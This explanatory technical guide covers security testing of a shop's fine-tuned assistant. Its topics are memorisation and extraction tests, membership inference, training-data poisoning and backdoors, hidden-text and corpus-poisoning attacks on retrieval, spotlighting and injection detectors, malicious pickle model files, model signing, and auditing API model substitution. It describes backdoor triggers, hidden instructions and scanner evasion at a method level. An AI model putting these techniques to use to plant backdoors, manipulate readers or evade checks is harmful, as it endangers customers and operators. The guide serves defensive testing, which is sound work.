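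Canaries are invented secrets that testers plant in training data so that they can look for them later. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) introduced a way of measuring how well a model has memorised one. The shop could add an invented conversation in which a customer gives a random six-digit locker code. After training, the tester calculates how likely the model considers the same sentence with each of the million possible codes, and ranks the codes from most to least likely. The canary's exposure is

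exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary)

If the planted code ranks first, its exposure is log₂(1,000,000) − log₂(1) = 19.9 − 0, or about 20 bits. An attacker who tried codes in the model's order would get it on the first guess. A code ranked 1,000th has an exposure of about 10 bits, and one ranked 500,000th has an exposure of 1 bit. In *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023), Jagielski explains that the expected exposure is about 1 bit when the model has memorised nothing.

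High scores can also occur by luck. A canary that the model has not memorised has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking in the top thousand of a million candidates, so a tester who plants 1,000 such canaries should expect about one to score 10 bits or more. The maximum score depends on the number of candidates. A canary that ranks first among 100 codes scores only 6.6 bits, so testers should compare exposures only when the number of candidates is the same.

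Ranking is more sensitive than asking the model for the code. As *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) explains, training can make the planted code slightly more likely without making it likely enough for the model to produce. Ranking requires access to the model's probabilities, which the shop has because it holds the weights. A canary planted before cleaning tests the cleaner first, and if the cleaner removes it, its low exposure is not evidence about memorisation.

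Extraction tests check whether a model reproduces real training text. In the usual method, described in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), testers give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from the training data and check whether it produces the other 50. Similar early attacks recovered hundreds of passages word for word, including rare and sensitive ones. Later researchers extracted training text from commercial systems by getting around their safeguards, and reconstructed some books almost completely from models with public weights. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, obtained varying amounts of book text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. All four had safeguards when the researchers tested them, though they are no longer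 the newest models.

A model can reproduce a passage exactly without having memorised it, because some text is easy to predict. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on Wikipedia articles. The model correctly completed 7.54% of ten-token passages from its training data, but also 1.84% of comparable passages that it had never seen, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions were false positives. Another test used an existing method that searches for a prompt to draw out a particular sentence. The method worked on a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also on a remark that a basketball player made long after the model's training ended.

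Cooper and colleagues recommend scoring each suspected passage against similar text that the model cannot have seen. The shop could use conversations from after the training date. If k of N such controls score at least as high as the suspected passage, then

p = (1 + k) / (N + 1)

If none of 999 controls scores as high, p is 0.001, meaning that a conversation outside the training data would score that high only about once in 1,000 times. The controls must resemble the training conversations in length, format and subject, or the comparison is misleading.

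A passage may have been in the training data even if a test fails to extract it. The model may not have memorised the passage, or the test's prompts may not have triggered it. With a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, Cooper and colleagues found that even a 10⁻²⁷ probability of generating a book passage could be evidence of memorisation. Nobody could extract such a passage by repeated sampling. For the shop, text like this is a much smaller risk than a card number that the assistant produces whenever someone types the words before it.

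Membership inference tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training set. Learning this can be harmful even if the model reveals none of the record's text, for example when the training set contains only complaints about a medical product. In the classic method, described in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025), the attacker trains several imitations of the target model, some with the record and some without. The attacker then checks which group the target resembles more closely.

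The signal weakens as models and datasets grow, because each record has less influence, especially if the model sees it only once or twice. Hayes and Shumailov (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, applied one of the strongest known attacks to models with up to a billion parameters. The attack worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. AUC is the chance that the attack scores a random training record above a random outside record, so guessing would achieve 0.5. The shop should be careful about relying on this result, because it may have trained its model on the same conversations several times. AUC is also an average, so it can hide a few unusual records that the attack identifies easily.

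### Planted records

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or changes training records to influence the model's behaviour. The attacker often wants a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. At the shop, a customer might submit conversations in which an odd phrase always leads to a refund. Planting text in documents that the application retrieves later is a different attack, because it does not change the model.

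*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack succeeded if a model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

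The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The researchers also fine-tuned an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. This test is closer to the shop's situation than the tests on models trained from scratch.

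The 250 documents in this study only made models produce gibberish, a simple and fairly harmless behaviour, and Anthropic leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The study also did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, the researchers taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and more training on clean data gradually weakened the effect.

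In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining data survives later training on clean data. They poisoned only the pretraining data of three models, the largest with 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to train the models as agents that run commands on a computer. The trigger was a file path containing a company's name, and the planted behaviour was a command to download and run an attacker's program. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test prompts.

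The backdoor was much weaker when the researchers reduced the poison to 2,500 documents and used a rare string of characters as the trigger. The agent issued the command for only 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 attempts at each, though they ran this version only once. Planting a harmful action that reliably survives further training therefore seems to take many more than 250 documents, at least in models of this size.

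The effect of model size on the risk is less clear. Hu and colleagues' attack became more effective as their models grew. But when Graf and colleagues used planted comments to make models favour one company over another, instruction tuning removed more of the effect in larger models. Results on later training also differ. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 90 of 24,500 fine-tuning examples produced a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time, but a later round of clean training on people's preferences deactivated it. A similar round barely affected Hu and colleagues' backdoor. The shop should therefore not count on later training to remove poison that its data checks missed.

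### The chance that an audit finds nothing

Suppose an attacker has planted 250 of the shop's 10 million records, or 1 in 40,000. An auditor reads a random sample of n records. If p is the poisoned share, the chance that the sample contains no poisoned record is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 conversation in 40,000 is planted, an auditor could spend weeks reading a random sample of 10,000 and still have about a 78% chance, or (1 − 1/40,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, of seeing only genuine ones. A 95% chance of including at least one planted conversation would require a sample of about 120,000. Sampling is even less effective for web data. If 1 document in 200,000 is poisoned, a sample of 10,000 has about a 95% chance of missing every poisoned document.

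The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises a poisoned record on sight. If she recognises only half of them, she must check twice as many records for the same chance of success. In their most effective attack, Hu and colleagues made the poison look like ordinary technical writing, such as a note about a software change, and varied its topic and style. An auditor might read one of these documents and see nothing wrong.

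Automated filters can read every record, but they have the same difficulty. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 harmless ones, so a random sample of 250 would almost certainly include some poisoned examples. The researchers tried three anomaly detectors, set to flag 2% of examples, and a language model that judged each example's quality. Most configurations found no poisoned examples, whereas flagging 2% at random would have found two on average. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that survived all 11 data-level defences they tried, although its strength depended on the share of the data that was poisoned rather than the number of poisoned records.

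### Clean data and the finished model

If the shop's reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen records after cleaning and find no identifiers, they can be 95% confident that less than about 0.1% of all the cleaned records contain one they would recognise. In a set of 10 million, that could still mean nearly 10,000 records with identifiers. The check also covers only the shop's own conversations. The supplier trained the original model on data the shop has never seen, so the model could have memorised other people's details or acquired a backdoor before the shop downloaded it.

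Cleaning the data also has no effect on a model already trained on it. If the shop finds Priya's card number in the data a month later, deleting the record will not remove the number from the model. The surest remedy is to go back to the downloaded model and train it again on the corrected conversations.

Ordinary performance tests are little help in finding a backdoor, so testers have to examine the model itself. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model, and almost never issued the planted command without the trigger.

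## Screening prompts and retrieved documents before the model reads them

The shop's help page on broken kettles has a few paragraphs of official text, followed by customers' tips. Several programs handle the page before the model reads it, and testers insert something different at each step. A parser extracts the text, and a cleaner removes hidden text and invisible characters. Other software cuts the result into chunks of a few hundred words and stores them in a search index. When a customer asks about a refund, the application checks which chunks she may see, retrieves those that best match her question, and adds them to the prompt, labeled as untrusted.

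| Step | What the tester inserts | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | A file whose stored text differs from what people see on screen | The extracted text contains a figure that no human reviewer saw |
| Removing hidden text | An instruction in an image description or in invisible characters | The instruction is still there after cleaning |
| Chunking | A tip long enough for the software to cut in two | The second half loses the heading "Customer tips" and reads like official text |
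| Indexing | A tip with an invented word in it, which the tester later deletes | A search for the word still finds the tip |
| Permission check | An invented word in one customer's order record | A search under another customer's login returns the record |
| Retrieval | Several tips that give the same false refund limit | The tips crowd the official policy out of the results |
| Labelling | A tip that claims to come from staff | The assistant trusts it more than an ordinary tip |

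### Why testers use the real ingestion path

OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to plant an instruction in a document and let the application ingest it, rather than write it into the prompt themselves. If a tester pastes the instruction into the prompt and the model obeys it, she does not know whether the application's sanitizer would have removed it from a document. If she plants it in a document and the model does not obey it, the model may have resisted the instruction, or the search may not have returned the document. Including an invented word in the instruction lets her find out which happened, because she can look for that word in the parser's output, the index and the finished prompt.

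The tester searches the index directly, because the model's answer can hide a retrieval failure. The guide also recommends planting instructions in documents that do not rank first for a question, because many search systems rank their results a second time and can move an unexpected chunk to the top.

### Text that people cannot see

Suppose the help page links to a spreadsheet of refund limits. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) describes a spreadsheet cell that stores 1,000,000 but displays $1,000 because its number format divides the value by a thousand. Widely used extractors return the stored number, so a manager could approve a limit of $1,000 while the assistant reads 1,000,000. An injection detector would miss this because the file contains no hidden text or instructions.

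Li examined ten text extractors for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files and found 31 kinds of location where their output can differ from what a person sees. In 19 of them, at least one extractor read invisible content, and in the other 12, at least one dropped visible content. The number-format trick misled all four chat assistants Li tested, and three of four coding agents, in at least nine trials out of ten. Testers can catch these differences by comparing the extracted text with an image of the document. Checking every file this way is expensive, because having a model read the images costs roughly a hundred times as much as extracting the text.

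Hidden content is also common in harmless files. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (2026) found that five constructions, including hidden columns and image descriptions, each occur in 2.75% to 16.5% of ordinary Office documents. Rejecting every file that has one would block a lot of legitimate work.

Any check for hidden text has to run before the parser reduces a document to plain text. Flattening a PDF can remove the positions and drawing instructions that show a sentence was invisible, according to *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026). PromptGuard, a classifier from Meta, caught few of the paper's hidden instructions when it received only the extracted text. A detector that also used the file's structure scored the doctored file higher than its clean counterpart in all 973 pairs. The researchers generated these PDFs themselves and do not claim that the detector would do as well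 on real ones.

*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) measured how often models followed instructions hidden in web pages using five methods. The table gives attack success rates per query. "All defences" adds a rule that every sentence of the answer must cite a retrieved passage.

| Hiding place | No cleaning | Hidden markup removed | Characters normalised | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
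| Hidden text | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Text positioned off the screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Labels for screen readers | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |

Both cleaning methods work on text hidden in some places but have almost no effect on text hidden in others, and neither does much against text hidden in screen-reader labels. A tester who tries only white text on a white background could easily conclude, wrongly, that the cleaner works on all hidden text.

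### Permissions and deleted documents

A search engine that ranks documents by relevance can return another customer's order record. In *Securing the Agent*, a 2026 paper on retrieval for several client organisations, searches without a permission check leaked another client's data in 98–100% of probes. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) lists several places where applications can check permissions: filters on each chunk's metadata (such as its owner and source), separate indexes for different groups of users, and gateways outside the database.

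The timing of the permission check matters. According to *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting retrieval systems, applications commonly fetch the best matches first and check permissions afterwards. In one experiment it cites, this exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. In another, a rule inside the database cut leaks between clients from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. Such a rule depends on correct metadata, so when the shop's software splits an order record into chunks, it must copy the owner's identity to every chunk. To test this, the tester should put an invented word near the end of a long record as well as at the beginning.

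OWASP AI Exchange also recommends testing whether an attacker could recover text from a stolen copy of the index. Many indexes store each chunk as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the tester tries to reconstruct the original text from those numbers.

Deleting a document from the website may leave copies in the index or a cache of recent searches. To check, the tester posts a tip, confirms that a search finds it, deletes it and searches again. She repeats the test after correcting a page and after restricting who may read it. If old versions remain, the assistant may keep quoting last year's refund limit or reading a malicious tip that the shop's moderators removed months ago.

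### Corpus poisoning

In corpus poisoning, an attacker adds false or biased documents to the collection that an application searches. Unlike poisoned training data, these documents can affect answers as soon as the application indexes them. For the attack to work, the search must return the planted text and the model must base its answer on it.

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, planted passages written to support a wrong answer to each of 100 questions. The search gave the model five passages per question. With one planted passage per question, 60 of the 100 answers contained the attacker's answer, and with five, 96 did. These counts include answers that mentioned the false claim only to reject it. A second count, in which a language model judged the answers, found that 35 endorsed the claim with one planted passage. The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, a small model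 from 2024, so newer models may resist the attack better.

A detector based on statistics of the search scores stopped 59 of the 60 attacks that used one planted passage and would otherwise have succeeded, but it stopped none that used five. When most of the retrieved text is poisoned, a planted passage no longer stands out. The shop's tester should therefore try five similar tips posted from five accounts as well as a single tip, since a real attacker could do the same.

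Defences can also cause errors. Dahal and Xiong recommend running each question four times, with and without poison and with and without the defence. Measured by word matching, one filter, TrustRAG, removed the attacker's answer from 20 responses and introduced it into 20 others, so the total stayed at 60 and the filter seemed to make no difference. When the researchers read these responses, they confirmed 16 of the improvements but only 6 of the new errors. In the other 14, the model had mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it.

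Some attacks get past any check that examines one passage at a time. Dahal and Xiong also tested planted passages that produce the wrong answer only when combined with a genuine passage. An attacker can also flood the index with irrelevant documents so that the right one never appears in the search results. *RAGuard* (2026), a defence against false facts, explicitly excludes this attack from its evaluation.

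### Labels and spotlighting

The shop might label each chunk with its author and date, and tell the model to prefer official sources. A tester can try to forge the label by setting her display name to the support team's, or by editing the author field in a document before uploading it. She posts the same false refund limit under the forged name and under an ordinary name, then compares the assistant's answers. If the assistant repeats the limit more often under the forged name, an attacker can use the same forgery to make false information more likely to appear in answers. The application should identify the author by the account that posted the text, because the writer cannot edit that record.

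Spotlighting is a family of methods for marking untrusted text so that a model can distinguish it from instructions. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, describe three versions:

- Delimiting puts a marker before and after the document and tells the model to obey nothing in between.
- Datamarking also puts a marker between all the words, so that every part of the document carries the signal.
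- Encoding converts the document into a code such as base64, which a capable model can read but would not confuse with its instructions.

In tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, delimiting roughly halved the attack success rate, datamarking cut it from about 50% to 3%, and encoding reduced it to zero when the task was to summarise a document. But encoding also made the model much worse at ordinary tasks. The attacks were simple, each asking the model to reply with a single keyword, and the models date from 2023. An attacker who knows the delimiter can type the closing marker so that the text after it appears to be outside the document. A tester should try this and confirm that the application removes any copy of the marker from incoming text.

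It is unclear why spotlighting works. Hines and colleagues designed it as a continuous signal of where text came from. Google tried a version in its Gemini models that inserts a marker every eight characters of an email. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that this version works mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger an attack. If so, spotlighting may give little protection against phrases that the markers don't break up, and the shop should test it in every language its customers use.

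Spotlighting also does not help the model detect a false refund limit. Warning the model may not help either. When Dahal and Xiong added an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence, the share of answers that endorsed the attacker's claim rose from 35% to 61%.

### Why malicious sentences are harder to define than invisible characters

The Unicode standard defines a form of text normalisation called NFKC, which converts full-width letters and other variants into ordinary ones. Each input has exactly one correct output, so a tester can compare the shop's output with it character by character. NFKC does not change zero-width spaces or Cyrillic letters that look Latin, so the shop needs further rules for these. Those rules involve choices, because some emoji need an invisible joining character, but once the shop has written them, a program can check whether the software follows them.

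No specification defines which instructions are malicious. Help pages consist largely of instructions, such as "send the kettle back before requesting a refund". Hines and colleagues give the example of a request to transfer fifty dollars to a numbered account, which may be harmless when the user types it and an attack when it appears in a document. Whether such a request is malicious depends on who wrote it and what the user wanted. Guo and Wei found that 49% of the attacks that got past their defences were plainly visible instructions in the body of a page.

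### How injection detectors work

An injection detector is a program that estimates whether a piece of text contains an attack. Most are small language models trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. The detector gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and the application blocks anything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text.

Other designs, several of which *PVDetector* (2026) compares, look for different signs. One measures how improbable the text is, since some attacks contain strings that no person would write. Another alters the input slightly and checks whether the model's responses diverge. A third monitors whether the model's attention shifts from its instructions to the document. A general-purpose model can also be given the user's request and judge whether the document contains instructions to do something else.

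In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen detectors on text that agents receive from their tools. One benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Liu planted attacks in the retailer's product names, which an outside seller might write. AgentDojo covers office work, travel and banking, and BIPIA covers emails, tables and code. For five of the detectors, the table shows false alarms at the detector's default threshold and detection rates at a threshold that gives 1% false alarms on each benchmark.

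| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo | Tasks blocked, AgentDojo | Detection, AgentDojo | Detection, τ-bench | Detection, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

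PIGuard does best on BIPIA but misses nearly every attack in AgentDojo. Its developers trained it on 1,116 examples in BIPIA's format. Training on the format seems to matter more than training on the attacks. PIGuard's training data included most of the τ-bench attacks as short prompts, but the detector caught these no more often than the rest. Liu found no overlap between Horizon-Labs' training data and any of the benchmarks, but its developers had trained it on text resembling tool output. The shop should therefore test detectors on its own order records and help pages. Liu's detection rates are upper limits, because none of the attacks were adapted to the detector.

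Testers should also try long documents. Several of these detectors accept only 512 tokens, roughly 400 words, and Liu followed the detectors' documentation in cutting off anything beyond that. An instruction at the end of a long tip would then reach the model unscreened, unless the application splits the tip and checks each part.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose the shop screens one million documents, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 95% of malicious documents and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. It flags 95 of the malicious documents and misses 5. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless documents, or 9,999. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the roughly 10,100 alerts are real.

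The share of alerts that are real is called precision. If p is the share of documents that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

precision = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

The detector is still useful because it reduces a million documents to 10,100 and keeps most of the attacks. At one minute per alert, though, a reviewer would need about four working weeks to read them. For half of the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. To show that a detector is this accurate, testers would have to run it on more than 30,000 harmless documents without a false alarm. *PVDetector* set its thresholds with 100 harmless queries. Even if none of the 100 causes an alarm, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 3%.

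In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) calculated that a detector with an excellent score on a balanced test had a precision of 89% when one input in ten was an attack, but 7% when one in a thousand was. The detector also flagged about a third of harmless prompts on security topics, most of them with near-certainty, so raising the threshold would not have helped much. A customer who asks a shop's chatbot whether a suspicious message is a scam could easily set off such a detector.

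### What blocking does to legitimate tasks

False alarms add up over a task. If the assistant reads ten documents to answer a question and the detector wrongly blocks 1% of them, about 10% of tasks lose at least one document (1 − 0.99¹⁰), assuming independent errors. In Liu's tests, PIGuard gave the highest possible score to a message confirming a password change. An agent that stopped at every alert would have failed that task even though nobody was attacking it.

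Blocking a document can also keep an agent from completing the user's task when the alarm is correct, because the malicious document may contain information that the user needs. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* reports an experiment in which an agent protected by PromptGuard completed 16.19% of users' tasks under one attack. An agent that researchers had retrained to check each action against the user's request completed 58.10%, although PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks.

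If the shop's filter removes whole pages, anyone who posts an obviously malicious tip under the returns policy can hide the policy from every customer who asks about it. A tester can check for this by posting such a tip and asking an ordinary question about returns. The assistant should still answer from the official text, which it can do only if the shop screens and blocks each tip separately.

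## Checking where a model file came from and whether it has been altered

The shop downloaded its model from a public repository, so it depends on a supplier it has never met and on anyone who could alter the files that supplier uploaded. The download is a folder of files, and altering any of them can change what the assistant does.

| Part | What it does | What an altered copy could do |
|---|---|---|
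| Weights | Determine what the model generates from a prompt | Change the model's behaviour, or run code if the file format allows it |
| Configuration | Gives the model's dimensions and default settings | Change the settings, or direct the loader to a file of code |
| Tokenizer | Converts text to tokens and tokens back to text | Make the model read or write different words from those people see |
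| Chat template | Arranges the system prompt, messages and tool results, and adds the markers between them | Insert a hidden instruction into every prompt |
| Code, in some downloads | Runs models with an unusual design | Do anything the shop's server account may do |

The chat template is easy to overlook because it is a short script, but every conversation passes through it. A tester can run it on a few known messages and compare the resulting prompt with the expected one.

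### How loading a file can run code

Many weight files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) explains how loading a pickle file can run harmful code. The file contains instructions for a small virtual machine inside Python. Most of them rebuild data, such as lists of numbers, but one kind imports a function from a Python library and another calls it. Python needs these two kinds to rebuild complicated objects, but the file's author can use them to call a function that runs commands on the computer. The commands run while the weights are loading, before anyone has typed a prompt.

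At the shop, such a command could copy the key the assistant uses for the refund service. Testing the assistant's answers would not reveal this, because the weights could be exactly the ones the supplier trained.

PyTorch, the software library that loads many of these files, now uses a restricted loader by default, which accepts only functions on an approved list. A file in the safetensors format contains a header with the name, shape and number type of each array, followed by the numbers, so the loader has no function calls to execute. The format does not protect the tokenizer, the template or any code in the same folder, and the numbers can still encode harmful behaviour. A team that converts a pickle file to safetensors has to load the pickle once, and should do so on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or keys.

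### What file scanners miss

Static scanners list the functions that a pickle file would import if it were run, and compare them with a list of forbidden or permitted functions. Dynamic scanners load the file in isolation and record the system calls it makes. A list of forbidden functions is never complete, and a dynamic scanner records only what the file does during that test.

Scanners have found malicious model files. Pradhan and colleagues cite one search that found 91 among about 760,000 models and another that found 14 among 12,793. The rates are about 1 in 8,400 and 1 in 900, but the searches used different tools, and the number of malicious files each missed is unknown.

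Pradhan and colleagues also tested ten scanners against three new attacks. The most successful evaded the scanners 63% of the time, and an example of it got past PyTorch's restricted loader. The researchers designed these attacks to evade scanners, so an ordinary malicious file would probably be caught more often. But the result is a reason not to treat a clean scan as proof that a file is safe.

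The scanners also have bugs. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes three critical flaws in PickleScan, a widely used scanner, each of which let a malicious file through. According to The Hacker News (2025), JFrog reported them on 29 June 2025, and users had no fix until 9 September. Sonatype, another security company, found four more flaws. Two records published in July 2026 describe further misses, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-71353* (2026) in versions before 0.0.28 and an entry in the vulnerability database GCVE (2026) in versions before 0.0.33.

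The shop should therefore record the scanner's version with every result and rescan its stored files after each scanner update. A tester can check that the scanner works by giving it a pickle file whose only action is to write a line to a log. If the scanner flags the file, she should confirm that the shop's software refuses to load it.

### Hashing and signing, step by step

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing one byte of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. But if the expected hash comes from the page that hosts the model, an attacker who controls the page can replace both the file and the hash. A signature solves this by tying the hash to a key that the attacker does not have.

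The Open Source Security Foundation, or OpenSSF, maintains a tool that signs models of any size or format. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced its first full release in April 2025. The process has four steps:

1. The supplier's software hashes every file in the folder.
2. It writes a manifest, which, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains, lists each file's path and hash.
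3. The supplier signs the manifest with a private key.
4. The shop hashes the files it received, compares the results with the manifest, and checks the signature against the identity or public key that it expects.

Checking the signer's identity is easy to get wrong. The supplier can sign with an ordinary key pair, a self-issued certificate, or Sigstore, a service that links a signature to an account the signer already has. With Sigstore, the person checking has to name the expected account and the company that manages its login, as the commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show. The shop should get the account name from the supplier's contract, official website, or another source outside the downloaded folder. If it copies the name from the folder, an attacker can sign the folder with their own account and pass the check.

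To test the check, a tester prepares four folders that it should reject. She changes one byte of the weights in the first, edits the chat template in the second, adds an unlisted code file to the third, and signs the fourth with someone else's valid key. She then tries an old release with its genuine signature. The signature will verify, so the shop needs a separate rule about which release it accepts. In each case, she checks that the assistant fails to start, since a warning in a log will not stop an altered model from answering customers.

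Signing is still spreading. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the standard, reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting it. If a supplier does not sign its models, the shop can record the hashes at its first download and use them to detect later changes, but it cannot use them to tell whether the first copy was genuine.

The shop's extra training also changed the weights, so the supplier's signature no longer matches the model that customers use. The shop has to sign the new weights and keep the supplier's signature as evidence of where the original weights came from.

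### What a signature can establish

| Claim | Evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A particular party signed the files | The signature matches the expected identity or key | Whether someone stole the key or took over the account |
| The files have not changed since then | Every hash matches the manifest | Whether someone altered them before signing |
| The supplier built the model in a particular way | A signed record names the data, code and starting model | Whether the record is true and complete |

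An ordinary model signature supports the first two claims. The third needs a provenance record, which describes how the supplier made the model. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif points out that signing the stored files does not cover the origin of the training data, and that two common formats for recording a model's ancestry, CycloneDX and SPDX, provide no cryptographic verification. Google (2025) plans to extend signing to datasets and to tamper-proof records of how developers made a model. Even then, a supplier could sign a false statement about the training data, because a signature shows only who made the statement.

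A model can pass all of the shop's checks and still be unsafe. If a supplier unknowingly trains on poisoned data, for example, it will sign weights that contain a backdoor.

### Testing a model that the shop cannot download

Suppose the shop pays a provider to run the same open model instead of running it itself. The shop then reaches the model through an API, an interface that accepts prompts and returns text, so it has no file to hash. The provider could save money by substituting a smaller model or by quantising the right one, which means storing its weights with fewer bits.

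A model's answer when asked its name is weak evidence of which model it is. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, gave several models a system prompt that told them they were Meta's Llama, and most of them then identified themselves as Llama. Without that prompt, the models usually gave only their family name, which does not distinguish a large version from a small or quantised one.

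Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the answers statistically instead. A tester at the shop would do this in four steps:

1. State the null hypothesis, the assumption that the test tries to disprove. Here it is that the provider's answers follow the same probability distribution as the genuine model's.
2. Collect samples. She sends 25 prompts, ten times each, to the provider and to a copy of the model that she runs herself, which gives 250 answers from each.
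3. Measure the distance between the two sets. She compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where they have the same token.
4. Decide. She shuffles the 500 answers into two random groups many times and measures the distance each time. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, she rejects the null hypothesis.

The distance in the third step is called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. If R is the average number of matches between two reference answers, A the average between two API answers, and B the average between one of each, then

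MMD = R + A − 2B

For example, if two reference answers match at 20 of 50 positions on average, two API answers match at 22, and a reference answer and an API answer match at 18, the distance is 20 + 22 − (2 × 18) = 6. If both sets came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

A test's power is the chance that it detects a real difference. With ten samples per prompt, this test had a median power of 77.4% against several kinds of quantisation and watermarking, so it would miss a typical change about a quarter of the time. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. When Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services running Llama models in summer 2024, it flagged 11 of them. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

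### Quantisation and system prompts

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a different method to check whether an API runs the genuine model. For each prompt, the tester gets one answer from the API and 100 from their own copy of the genuine model, scores all the answers by how unexpected their tokens are to that model, and records where the API's answer ranks. If the API runs the same model, its ranks should be spread evenly across prompts. The table gives each test's power, averaged over substitution rates from 0 to 100% of requests.

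| Change | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Hidden jailbreak prompt, Mistral 7B | 0.89–0.90 | 0.77–0.80 |
| Hidden jailbreak prompt, Gemma 2 9B | 0.86–0.89 | 0.75–0.82 |

Both tests accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, so a power of 0.05 is no better than chance. They can miss 8-bit quantisation completely, yet react strongly to a system prompt added to the correct weights. A rejection shows that the answers differ, but not why. The MMD test flagged one service every time because its answers lacked a leading space. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%.

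Honest providers also choose different settings, such as how randomly the model picks its words and how heavily the software penalises repetition. A test that allows for these differences has to tolerate larger deviations, which makes it less sensitive. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared tests after calibrating each on 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. When the provider used another model to answer 10% of 200 requests, both the rank test and the MMD test had zero power to detect it.

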